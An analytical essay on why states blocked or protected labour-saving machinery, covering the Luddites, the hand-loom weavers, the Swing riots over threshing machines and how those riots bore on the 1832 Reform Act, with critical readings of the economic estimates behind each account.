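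The nineteenth century fits the model fairly well. The House of Lords protected British landowners, who conceded the vote in stages and kept much of their power for decades. In Prussia, the landowning Junkers opposed factories in the east in the first half of the century. They came to accept industry after the 1850s, when an alliance with industrialists secured their position. In Russia, Nicholas I faced an attempted coup in 1825, and the state built only one railway line during his thirty-year reign. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, which Acemoglu and Robinson use, manufacturing output per person roughly quadrupled in Britain between 1800 and 1860 but rose by only about half in Austria-Hungary and a third in Russia.

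Foreign threats seem to have been another reason rulers changed course. Russia's government began building railways on a large scale after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Japan's rulers turned to industry after an American fleet entered Tokyo Bay in 1853. They left much of it to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government, which limited the risk that industrialists would challenge their rule.

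Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative, and nobody has measured how secure the rulers were. Nicholas I appointed every minister, and no policy could go ahead without his consent. One could easily classify him as secure, but then the model wrongly predicts that he would have welcomed railways. The Crimean defeat is also ambiguous, because it revealed a foreign threat and weakened the tsar at home, and either could have led his successor to adopt railways.

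The model also leaves out displaced workers. It assumes that new technology raises every citizen's output in the same proportion, so nobody loses a job, and it includes any resulting trouble in γ. It therefore explains Francis I's refusal of a railway better than a city's ban on a loom.

### Competition between cities

Desmet, Greif and Parente (2017), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, trace the change to competition between towns. A guild could keep a machine out of its own town but had no power over the next one. If the next town was far away, this hardly mattered, because few customers would pay to bring goods from there. If it was close, its workshops could adopt the machine, undercut the guild's prices and take its customers. The guild's members would then lose income whether or not they kept their ban, so they had little reason to resist.

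Desmet and colleagues argue that industrialization requires both a large market and many competing jurisdictions within reach of one another. They offer this as a reason why England industrialized so much earlier than China. Citing their work, Frey and Rahbari note that Chinese workers were still smashing imported sewing machines in the late nineteenth century.

Bessen's arithmetic gives the same result. Demand for one town's cloth is much more elastic than demand for cloth in general, because customers can switch to cloth from another town. The first town to mechanize may therefore need more workers than before, while neighboring towns lose work.

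William Lee's frame shows that a machine could move between countries regardless of the queen's decision. Lee took nine workmen and several frames to Rouen, according to the knitters' petition of 1657, and seven of the men later brought their frames back to England and improved them there.

Competition between towns explains why guilds gave up better than it explains why a national government sent soldiers to guard machines. British workers kept resisting with petitions and riots after the guilds had lost their power. Parliament could also have banned a machine nationwide, which would have ended competition between English towns and left only competition from abroad.

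Historians could test the two accounts by comparing where bans collapsed first. If Desmet and colleagues are right, it should have been where towns lay close together, however secure the ruler was, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson's account implies that the ruler's security should matter more than the distance between towns.

### The calculation in numbers

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the same ruler could ban a machine in one decade and defend it in the next.

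Suppose a ruler gains 5 by adopting a machine and loses 100 if overthrown, and that adoption gives displaced workers a 10 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler. The expected loss from revolt is 10, so adoption is worth 5 − 10 = −5 and the ruler blocks the machine.

Now suppose that a rival country has mechanized, and that a ruler who blocks the machine has an 8 percent chance of losing a war, which would also be a loss of 100. Adopting the machine avoids that expected loss of 8, so adoption is now worth 5 + 8 − 10 = +3 compared with blocking, and the ruler adopts. The workers are as dangerous as before, and the ruler is worse off than if the rival had not mechanized, so a government may back a machine it would have preferred nobody to invent.

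A ruler without a rival may also adopt the machine if he can cheaply reduce the risk of revolt. If repression costs 1 and cuts the risk to 3 percent, adoption is worth 5 − 1 − 3 = +1. If compensation costs 3 and cuts the risk to 1 percent, adoption is also worth 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. The two policies are equally good for the ruler, but compensation is better for the workers. A small change in the cost of either policy would give the ruler a reason to prefer one.

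Frey's account of Britain combines the second and third cases, because the government had foreign rivals and an army it could use at home. In the numerical example, a ruler who faces a rival and represses the workers gains 9 compared with blocking the machines and leaving the workers alone. Rivalry gives rulers a reason to adopt machines, but they still have a reason to control the workers who are displaced.

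### Telling the motives apart

Governments have had at least five recurring motives for backing machines. Most are discussed above, including rivalry in Japan, revenue in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and the influence of machine owners in Britain. Labor scarcity may have motivated the Chinese robot subsidies.

It is harder to document that governments wanted to weaken organized labor than that employers did. FEPS reports that Frey quotes the historian Jane Humphries on British manufacturers who knew the advantages of inventions that would "bypass artisan practices and controls". They could then hire children, who were cheaper than skilled adults and easier to control. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) also treats technology as a choice that affects how a society can distribute its resources. But governments may have had other reasons for protecting the machines that employers bought.

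Different kinds of evidence would point to each motive:

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Support grows after a defeat or a rival's advance, and goes first to arms, transport and exports | Support for goods that face no foreign competition |
| Revenue | The treasury estimates the extra tax in advance and favors industries that are easy to tax | Support that costs more than it could bring in |
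| Owners' influence | Owners lobbied for the measure, and legislators with a stake in the machine backed it more often than similar colleagues | Support for machines whose owners have little access to government |
| Labor scarcity | Wages and vacancies rise first, and support falls when unemployment rises | Support that continues through high unemployment |
| Weakening organized labor | Support follows strikes and favors unionized workplaces, even where the machine saves little money | Equal support where workers have no union |

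The motives overlap and can be hard to tell apart from the evidence. High wages, for example, can result from a successful strike or from a shortage of workers. Ministers' public statements are a poor guide because rivalry with a foreign power sounds better than a favor to mill owners. When support came and who received it are harder to fake. In early nineteenth-century Prussia, the government took an interest only in industries with military uses, according to the historian Clive Trebilcock, whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite. A state that mainly wanted revenue would have welcomed civilian factories too.

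### What votes change

The Luddites had no political rights, whereas workers today can "show up on Election Day" (Frey 2019, *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*). Votes make a government more likely to lose power, but losing does it less harm because it can run again. Suppose the harm from defeat is 20 instead of 100, and the benefit of adopting a machine is 5. If the machine angers enough people to raise the risk of defeat by 20 percentage points, adoption is still worth 5 − 4 = +1. If it raises the risk by 40 points, adoption is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and the government does better to block it.

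Votes also affect how a government deals with displaced workers. Repression becomes politically riskier because the workers and people who sympathize with them can vote against the government. That threat also gives the government more reason to offer compensation, and workers more reason to believe it will keep its promises.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, strong political competition leads rulers to adopt new technology because citizens remove those who withhold it. Once the model's economy is advanced enough for one ruler to adopt it, every later ruler does too. Frey, by contrast, thinks voters could bring the technology trap back.

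The disagreement is over who gains from new machines. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, everyone's income rises, while Frey has in mind periods such as 1770 to 1840, when British output per worker grew by 46 percent and average real wages stagnated. A government that blocks a machine will lose support if most voters gain from it, but blocking it can help the government stay in office if most voters lose, or if a minority loses badly enough to decide a close election.

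People who oppose automation in surveys don't necessarily vote on that basis. Frey and Rahbari cite a 2017 Pew survey in which 85 percent of Americans favored policies to limit the use of machines to dangerous work. Those respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and many may care more about other issues when they vote.

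## How the British state backed textile machinery against the Luddites

Few British cloth workers could vote in 1800, but old laws were on their side. A statute from the reign of Edward VI banned gig mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Another Tudor law limited the number of looms in one building, and a law of 1563 required apprenticeships. The workers asked Parliament to enforce these laws, not to pass new ones.

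### The woollen statutes

Workers in Wiltshire rioted when employers introduced gig mills there in about 1802. William Cunningham's history *The Industrial Revolution* notes that employers in Gloucestershire had already used similar machines for some time, and that nobody was sure whether these were the machines a Tudor statute had banned. Employers wanted Parliament to repeal the old laws, and in July 1803 they persuaded it to suspend them for a year.

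Gloucestershire weavers described what followed in a petition of February 1806, which appears in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. They said they had left the suspension unopposed because employers had promised to bring in a general revision of the laws at the next session, but the revision never came. Each year, according to the weavers, the employers waited until the session was nearly over and then asked for another suspension, saying there was no time to investigate. The weavers said that the employers, meanwhile, broke the suspended laws every day and made fortunes.

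A select committee, a small group of members appointed by the Commons to investigate, gave its reasons later that year in the *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture*. It first pointed to woollen exports, which had reached nearly £9 million a year, and gave most of the credit to machinery, which it said made British exports better and cheaper even as taxes and the cost of living rose. It also valued the growth of manufacturing for its effects on "our revenue and national strength".

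The committee then considered Yorkshire's small clothiers, who made cloth at home with their families and a few hired men and feared that factories would ruin them and turn them into wage laborers. The committee praised their way of life at length but thought the danger "wholly without foundation", at least for the present. Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, while the factories that caused the alarm made no more than 8,000 pieces a year. Factory owners could also afford experiments that small clothiers could not, and the small clothiers copied the ones that worked.

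The committee would not have wanted a law to stop factories even if they had been displacing the clothiers. It considered it every Briton's birthright to use his capital "according to his own discretion".

Cunningham found that the committee mainly asked whether gig mills damaged the cloth. Once its members were satisfied that the machines did not, they saw no reason to enforce the ban. Shearing frames, which trimmed the raised nap, were newer, and the old statutes did not cover them. The committee discussed the trouble the frames were causing in Yorkshire, where employers who bought them needed fewer men.

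These reasons fit Frey's explanation of why the British state changed sides, since they combine manufacturers' interests with foreign competition. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because the committee heard from people who expected to lose their independence and told them they were mistaken. A second committee recommended repeal in May 1808, and Parliament passed the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* in June 1809.

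Cotton workers had no such statutes. In June 1811, during a slump, a committee considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton and the west of Scotland. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* records that the committee rejected limits on labor-saving machines because the same argument would once have applied to the loom. It also refused to interfere with the terms on which people worked. The committee thought public money for the weavers would be "utterly inefficacious as to every good purpose" because it would raise unlimited expectations and upset the balance of labor between trades. It blamed the weavers' distress on falling sales of cotton goods.

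### Three regions, three machines

By then, knitters near Nottingham had begun breaking frames. The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a legendary local apprentice said to have smashed his stocking frame with a hammer. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) shows that the name covered three rather different conflicts.

In Nottinghamshire and the neighboring counties, the knitters objected to a new use of a long-used machine, the wide frame. It had made other goods without dispute, but employers began using it to knit flat cloth, which they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. This took less skill, and the knitters believed it violated the charter that Charles II had granted their company. They also objected to falling piece rates. When they broke into one employer's house in November 1811, they smashed all the wide frames and left the ordinary ones alone.

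The shearing frame could eliminate the trade of Yorkshire's croppers, who finished cloth by hand. From February 1812 the croppers attacked small workshops around Huddersfield that had installed the frames. By early April most of the small masters had dismantled their frames or lost them. The croppers then turned to the large mills. William Cartwright had fortified his at Rawfolds and kept soldiers there every night. About 150 armed men attacked a mill in the area that April, according to the University of Cambridge (2012), and the defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month, gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market.

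In Lancashire and Cheshire, rioters targeted power looms, and the attacks mixed with food riots and radical politics. A crowd of more than 3,000 wrecked the looms at a Stockport mill in daylight. At Middleton, the defenders of another mill killed five people. On April 24, rioters burned down a factory at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

People in all of these places had other grievances besides machines. Since 1807 Britain had been trying to blockade French-controlled ports under regulations known as the Orders in Council. The United States retaliated in 1809 by closing its ports to British ships, which cut off a major market for cotton and woollen cloth. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose. In April 1812 Yorkshire merchants reported over £1 million worth of unsold cloth in their warehouses.

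### Hanging, soldiers and informers

Frame-breaking already carried up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony under an act of 1788. In February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, asked Parliament to make it punishable by death. Bathurst, who also supported the bill, said that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords and asked whether there was not already enough blood in the penal code.

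The Frame-Breaking Act, UK Parliament's *52 George 3 c.16*, became law on March 20. It imposed the death penalty for breaking a stocking or lace frame, cutting the work on the frame, or forcing one's way into a building to do either. Most knitters rented their frames, so the Act also required anyone who had someone else's frame at home when it was damaged to tell the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48, or face a fine and prison.

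The Act was narrower than its reputation suggests, covering only knitting and lace machinery and the mills that prepared yarn for those trades. It did not cover Yorkshire's shearing frames or Lancashire's power looms, and it expired in March 1814. It may also have made convictions harder to get. George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, warned ministers that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could get someone hanged. Randall considers the Act useless for prosecutions but thinks that, together with more troops, it frightened the Midlands into an uneasy quiet.

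People often say there were 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had in Spain. Randall's figures roughly match that number. General Thomas Maitland had about 7,000 men around Manchester, and two other generals had 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Local militia in the northern counties may have added 24,000. The same garrisons also had to deal with food riots, so not all of these soldiers were guarding machines.

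A forum post about Dawson's *The Battle Against the Luddites* (2023) puts the number of soldiers deployed against the Luddites at 12,800 and compares them with the force Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. This comparison doesn't support the claim, in the publisher's description of the book, that as many British soldiers were fighting the Luddites as were fighting Napoleon there, because Wellington's army had received four years of reinforcements by 1812.

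Informers were less effective at first. Nottingham's corporation had £2,000 to offer in rewards but had to admit failure. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice of December 1811 that threatened death to anyone who gave information. Spies had particular trouble infiltrating the croppers, who could test a stranger by asking him to finish a piece of cloth. They had more success after the movement took in people from other trades, and in July 1812 a hatter in Halifax swore in a government spy.

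Spies' reports were often unreliable. In *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, Fitzwilliam, the Crown's representative in the West Riding, told the government that he had looked for evidence of Luddites drilling at night and found the stories "quite imaginary". He opposed the Luddites, and in the same letter he asked ministers to reward Cartwright for defending his mill and to offer a pardon to an accomplice in a recent shooting.

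Arrests in Yorkshire followed. In a September letter, Maitland mentioned seven men in custody from a group of about 18 and predicted that four of the seven would be sentenced to death (transcribed in *13th September 1812*, on the blog Luddite Bicentenary, 2012). In January 1813 a special court at York had 17 men hanged and others transported to the colonies. Since the Frame-Breaking Act did not apply to shearing frames, prosecutors had to rely on other capital charges, such as murder.

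### Repression or recovery

The government never compensated anyone for losing work to a machine. Destitute families could apply to their parish for poor relief, funded by local ratepayers, regardless of why they were poor. In June 1812 the government repealed the Orders in Council. Merchants and manufacturers were among those who had petitioned for this. The repeal promised to revive trade, but the American market did not reopen because the United States declared war on Britain the same month.

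The knitters had meanwhile tried Parliament again. Led by Gravenor Henson, whose later history popularized the story of Elizabeth I and the stocking frame, they collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July 1812, and Lord Sidmouth, the new Home Secretary, hoped nobody would ever propose such a bill again.

Troops and fortified mills are the explanation that best fits when the attacks on machines stopped. Economic recovery can't explain it, because according to Randall the attacks had largely ended in all three regions by the end of April 1812, when the Orders were still in force and food was expensive. Food riots continued into the summer. The York hangings also came too late, though historians generally date the end of the wider threat, including raids for guns, to the York trials.

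But the Luddites had also run out of easy targets, partly because their attacks had worked. Small masters in Yorkshire did not put their shearing frames back up, and the Middleton firm announced that it would stop using its power looms. Better trade may later have helped keep the peace, but in 1812 force protected the large mills. In terms of the model of a ruler's choices, the government paid for repression and left workers to bear the losses from displacement.

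### The hand-loom weavers

Cotton hand-loom weavers were the largest group of textile workers to lose out, and most of them had not taken part in the attacks. Parliament investigated their condition repeatedly over the next 25 years and had a good idea of what was happening to them. The 1827 report of its Select Committee on Emigration, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, described the shift from hand looms to power looms as being in "gradual but certain progress".

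The economist David Ricardo, who sat in the Commons, had changed his mind even earlier. He told the House in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, and in 1821 he published a chapter retracting that view. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes the change to his seeing the weavers' wages collapse firsthand. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), think the weavers' troubles probably influenced him but admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

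In December 1837 John Fielden, the member for Oldham, presented figures from a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester. According to Hansard, after paying for rent, fuel, soap and candles, each person had about 1½ pence a day left for food and clothing. Fielden wanted Parliament either to raise the weavers' wages by law or to cut the taxes on what they had to buy.

Most speakers agreed that the distress was real but rejected his remedies. Charles Hindley argued that a fixed wage would lead manufacturers to offer no work in bad times. Mark Phillips, a member for Manchester, predicted that the weavers themselves would undercut a legal minimum because they were desperate for work. Several members wanted to repeal the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Hindley counted machinery among the causes of the distress but thought it "impossible, at this time of day, to go back".

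Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister for trade and an MP for Manchester, did not believe that any law could relieve the weavers. He thought a royal commission would raise "delusive expectations", and had opposed it when the previous House voted for one that July. Now that the commission existed, he hoped it would settle the question for good.

The commission worked until 1841. According to Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, it concluded that the best way to help the weavers was to help them leave a dying trade. It thought individuals and charities should do this, rather than the government. One commissioner wrote that a weaver's best friends would help him "transfer his labour to other channels of industry".

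The advice was sound but hard to follow. In an 1835 debate, recorded in Hansard as *hand loom weavers*, one speaker described how other trades turned weavers away for fear that their own wages would fall. Hindley complained in 1837 that weavers who applied to the factories got nothing, while government agents were arranging factory contracts for farm laborers. So the state moved workers into new jobs when factories needed them, but it did not do the same for the weavers the power loom had impoverished.

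### How much workers lost

The fall in cotton weavers' pay is not in serious dispute. Acemoglu and Johnson use wages that the statistician George Wood compiled, in old pence per week:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers' pay | 240 | 99 |
| Factory workers' pay | 121 | 124 |
| Average across the cotton industry | 200 | 108 |
| Number of hand-loom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of power-loom workers | few | 11,000 |

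After adjusting for prices, they find that weavers' earnings fell by more than half in those 14 years. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income would have bought an average of 281 pounds of provisions around 1800 but only 103 around 1820. Some witnesses had reason to exaggerate because they were asking for help, but observers with little sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

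The power loom's part in the hand weavers' decline is less certain. In 1813, Britain had only 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 hand weavers, whose pay had already been falling for years. Their trade was easy to learn and had attracted far more people than it could support in a slump. The number of hand weavers held steady until the early 1830s, so until then the damage showed up in their pay. The power loom better explains the later decline. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 at least 100,000 power looms were in use.

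The real argument is about everyone else. Robert Allen, an economic historian, coined the phrase "Engels' pause" for the decades in which British output per worker grew while wages stagnated. His conclusion depends partly on how he measures prices, and other historians get different results for the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833:

| Wages and prices used | Rise in real wages, 1770–1833 |
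|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues' wages, Allen's prices | 8% |
| Kelly and colleagues' wages, Clark's prices | 13% |
| Feinstein's series | 21% |
| Clark's series | 40% |

Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index, but even the highest estimate puts wage growth at only about half a percent a year. The estimates all show little improvement before the 1810s. Wages begin to rise during that decade in Clark's figures, but not until the middle or late 1820s at the earliest in Allen's or Feinstein's.

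ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (December 2025) objects that this history is at best contested and is making people needlessly pessimistic about AI. It cites one study that found large material gains for workers after 1820, and another that found little change in labor's share of income between 1820 and 1870. It also blames war debts and bad harvests for some of the hardship. Finally, it argues that productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, so there was little new wealth for employers or workers to take.

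That last point is a good reply to the claim that factory owners captured an enormous national windfall, but it doesn't show that wages rose. If anything, it helps explain why they didn't. Both studies ITIF cites cover the years after 1820, when most historians think conditions were beginning to improve or soon would. ITIF doesn't say who wrote the studies or when, which matters because new price indexes have changed the results in this field. It also dismisses "Engels's pause" partly because of Friedrich Engels's politics, though the phrase and the evidence for it are Allen's.

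ITIF is writing about the average worker, and the average could have risen while weavers and croppers were ruined. Acemoglu and Johnson report no mass unemployment in these years, because growing industries absorbed people from the countryside. A member of Parliament looking at the whole economy could therefore believe in good faith that machines were not harming the country. But a weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have seen his own pay collapse before the recovery came, even by the optimists' dating. On Allen's figures, he would have been about 50 before wages in general began to rise.

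## Threshing machines, the Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

A threshing machine could take away a farm laborer's winter work within days, whereas the power loom took decades to ruin the hand-loom weavers. Laborers threshed by beating the crop with a flail, a stick that swings from a long handle, to separate the grain from its husks. They worked in barns, so threshing gave them wages in months when there was little to do in the fields. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), it had provided up to half of a rural laborer's winter income. The paper cites a landowner from near Canterbury who counted 23 barns in his parish, which had no machines, and reckoned that they would give at least 15 men threshing work until May.

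Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought few of them before 1810. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain as before, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. Dell describes farmers turning to the machines to cut their wage bills when profits fell after the Napoleonic Wars. Women and boys could do much of the remaining work. Cheaper cotton cloth had created jobs because customers bought far more of it, but cheaper threshing could create few because the harvest limited how much grain there was to thresh.

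Unemployment probably rose by 7.6 percentage points from summer to winter where threshing machines had spread, and by 5.5 points elsewhere. Caprettini and Voth describe these figures as winter unemployment rates, but the average winter rate in their table is 12.8 percent. Summer unemployment was no higher in places with machines, as one would expect if the machines replaced only winter work.

### The riots of 1830

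The riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in November and ended the following spring. Rioters burned haystacks and barns, extorted money and food, and broke machines. Many farmers, landowners and clergymen received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure whose name may refer to the swinging stick of the flail. Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, making the riots the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

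Laborers had plenty of other reasons to riot. Harvests had been poor, Irish immigrants competed for work, and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private fields, had deprived many families of the place where they kept a cow or a few sheep. Until recently, historians had no way to measure how much the machines added to these grievances.

### Counting machines and riots

Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with its machine, and others listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines mentioned in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of official farming surveys, and compared the total for each of 9,674 parishes with the number of riots there between 1830 and 1832.

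Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6 percent of those without. After adjusting for population density, the share of people in farming, distance from the first riots and other differences, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

This simple estimate could be too low. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would leave the angriest parishes with few of them. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many laborers to employ that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plow. Newspaper advertisements also missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where Caprettini and Voth know rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had ever had one advertised. Many of the parishes they count as having no machine must have had one, which would shrink the measured difference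 between parishes with and without machines.

To get around both problems they used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and in Britain wheat did better on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay should therefore have had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how angry the laborers were. Clay parishes did have fewer machines, and also fewer riots:

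| | Adjusted for parish characteristics | Also adjusted for region |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in an all-clay parish, compared with one with no clay | −0.034 | −0.033 |
| Riots in an all-clay parish, compared with one with no clay | −0.218 | −0.214 |
| Riots per extra machine, estimated from soil | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Riots per extra machine, simple estimate | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The soil estimate is the difference in riots divided by the difference in machines. It is 16 to 19 times as large as the simple estimate, and Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to the problems that make the simple estimate too low.

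The undercount probably also inflates the soil estimate of 6.5 riots per machine. If newspapers and surveys recorded about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, the actual difference in machines between clay and light soils was about nine times the recorded one. Dividing by that larger difference gives about 0.7 riots per machine. On that reading, the 6.5 is the number of riots per recorded machine.

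A second reason to doubt the estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is that it implies more riots than took place. The data contain about 600 machines and just under 3,000 riots, but at that rate the machines would have caused some 3,900. The statistical margin of error is wide, at roughly 3 to 10 riots per machine, and even the low end would attribute nearly two thirds of the riots to the machines, which seems like a lot given the harvests and other causes. Soil may also have affected rioting in some other way, for instance if wheat farms relied more on laborers hired by the day.

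Caprettini and Voth checked for such differences and found that clay and light-soil parishes were alike in population density, occupations, spending on poor relief and the share of land under cereals. They were also equally peaceful before 1830, while the machines were still spreading, and the light-soil parishes became more violent only in the Swing years. It is therefore reasonable to believe that threshing machines caused riots, and probably more of them than the simple estimate implies. But 6.5 is not the number of riots a farmer could expect from buying a machine.

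### Where the machines did less harm

The link between threshing machines and riots was much weaker in some places than in others. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the half closer to industry, the link was only a third as strong as in the half farther away, presumably because laborers who lost their threshing work could leave for a town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These comparisons use the simple method, because the soil method loses power in smaller samples, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

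A nearby town helped farm laborers only while it had jobs for them. After 1815, laborers from the Norfolk village of Swanton Abbott moved to Norwich to work as weavers. By the end of the 1820s, about 1,500 of the city's looms were running, down from as many as 10,000. In January 1831, a Norwich weaver and three brothers from Swanton Abbott burned the grain stacks of several farmers in the village.

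### Magistrates give way, the Home Office does not

Local magistrates, most of them landowners, had to deal with the riots first. In September 1830, magistrates near Canterbury told the Home Office that a gang of more than 200 was destroying machines at midnight and that intimidation made the culprits hard to find, according to a letter in The National Archives.

By November some magistrates agreed with the rioters that farmers should stop using threshing machines. The Peel Web's *The Swing Riots in Norfolk, 1830* reproduces a notice that the magistrates of North Walsham issued on November 24. They wrote that the disturbances "principally arise from the use of Threshing Machines" and from low pay. They asked landowners and farmers to stop using the machines and to pay able-bodied men ten shillings a week. They also promised to enforce the law against rioters, but thought severe measures would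 be unnecessary if landowners gave the poor proper work.

Two days later the High Sheriff of Norfolk, Lord Orford, Sir Jacob Astley and other landholders resolved not to use threshing machines on their own land. They were under some pressure. The Spectator reported that a crowd had thrown stones at Astley on his way to the meeting and that he had taken refuge in a brewery. The concession did not calm the county at once. The next day several hundred people wrecked the machinery of a paper mill, worth nearly £2,000.

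These landowners gave up a machine for fear of unrest, as Frey says rulers did before the Industrial Revolution. They lost little by doing so, because laborers without winter work fell back on poor relief, and a parish that mechanized might save on wages only to spend more on the poor. The magistrates also lived among the rioters, who could burn their barns.

A revolution had overthrown the king of France in July, and Lord Melbourne, Home Secretary in the government that took office that November, suspected political agents were behind the riots, according to Norfolk Record Office's *He will have the Dance of Swing* (2022). On November 23, the day before the North Walsham notice, a royal proclamation in The Gazette offered £500 for each person convicted of setting the fires, equal to 19 years' pay for a laborer earning ten shillings a week. In a December circular, Melbourne told magistrates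 to resist the rioters' demands and reminded them that the law protected threshing machines like any other property.

The government sent troops and set up a special commission to try the prisoners. In Wiltshire, according to Byers's *Special Commission for Wilts*, more than 300 people awaited trial, nearly three quarters of them for destroying machinery. Twenty-three were accused of breaking a single threshing machine, which belonged to the county's member of Parliament. In total, judges passed 252 death sentences but spared most of the condemned. Historians usually put the number of executions at 19, though Norfolk Record Office gives nine. The government also transported about 450 people to Australia.

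The Swing riots are harder than the Luddite episode to reconcile with the claim that no state ever backed a machine knowing it would eliminate jobs. The parliamentary committee on wool had told small clothiers that their fears were unfounded. But in 1830 the government's own magistrates said in print that threshing machines were causing distress, and ministers still protected the machines.

It's less clear whether the rioters slowed the spread of threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth studied what caused the riots, and their count of machines stops in July 1830, just before the riots began. Promises like the one in Norfolk show that some landowners gave up machines for a while, but not for how long.

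### The election of 1831

The riots may have had a larger effect on people who took no part in them. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote in 1830. Many constituencies were small market towns, some with hardly any inhabitants left, while Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no MPs of their own. Of the two main factions in Parliament, the Whigs wanted to give votes to more property owners and seats to the industrial cities, while the Tories opposed any reform.

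Acemoglu and Robinson have a theory of why an elite facing unrest might give up power. Rioters show that a revolution is possible, but the threat is brief. The elite could promise higher wages or cheaper bread, but nobody would believe the promise, because the elite would have no reason to keep it once the danger had passed. Economists call this time inconsistency. Votes are harder to take back, so extending the franchise makes the promise believable.

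*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015) tests part of this theory on the general election of April to June 1831. Lord Grey's Whig government had carried its reform bill in the Commons that March by 302 votes to 301. Grey then asked the king for an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. Most of the riots took place between the previous election, in the summer of 1830, and this one. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many had occurred within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies, finding an average of 9.4.

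They then found that constituencies with more riots nearby swung further toward reform, after accounting for how they had voted in the past, how their members had voted on an earlier reform proposal, and whether a local patron controlled the seat. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points, so that share was about 5.2 points higher in constituencies with at least 12 riots nearby than in those with one or none.

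Two checks support a causal reading. The riots were not associated with the result of the 1830 election, which took place before nearly all of them, so they were not concentrated in places that already favored the Whigs. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no measurable effect, as one would expect if voters were reacting to what they had seen.

The reformers' share of English seats rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. Multiplying 0.47 points per riot by the average of 9.4 riots gives an estimated effect of 4.4 points, or about a third of the rise. Aidt and Franck write that the riots account for about half, but they base this on adding 5.2 points to the 1830 figure, and 5.2 is 38 percent of 13.7. Even 38 percent overstates the riots' share, because 5.2 points is the gap between the most and least affected constituencies.

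Aidt and Franck's other methods give larger estimates. In one, they matched constituencies with more than one riot nearby to similar ones with at most one. They estimate that the riots raised the reformers' share by about 14 points in the affected places, or 11 points across England. They also used an instrumental variable, the number of days it took to walk to each constituency from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first riots, because rioting spread along the roads from there. That method gives estimates large enough to explain the whole swing. But Sevenoaks is close to London, and although Aidt and Franck adjust for links to the capital, they admit they cannot entirely rule out some other regional shock in those months.

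Comparing constituencies also misses anything that influenced voters everywhere, such as the news from France or newspaper reports of the riots. A third of the swing is therefore a cautious estimate of the local effect, and nobody has a good estimate of the total effect.

It is also unclear why people voted for the Whigs, because the number of seats won doesn't reveal voters' motives. Aidt and Franck believe voters feared revolution and hoped a limited reform would prevent it. Some farmers, though, shared the laborers' anger about tithes, the compulsory payments to the Church, and may have voted for the Whigs out of a more general discontent.

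The election was only one of the obstacles the bill faced. The Whigs had favored reform long before the riots, and they were already in office when they called the election. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. Grey resigned in May 1832 when he could not pass it, and riots broke out in towns in the Midlands and the North. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tories gave way. This second wave of unrest came mostly from townspeople who wanted reform, whereas the Swing rioters had made few political demands. The threshing machine helped to cause the Swing riots, and those riots helped to elect a reforming Parliament, but much else had to happen before the Reform Act became law on June 7, 1832.

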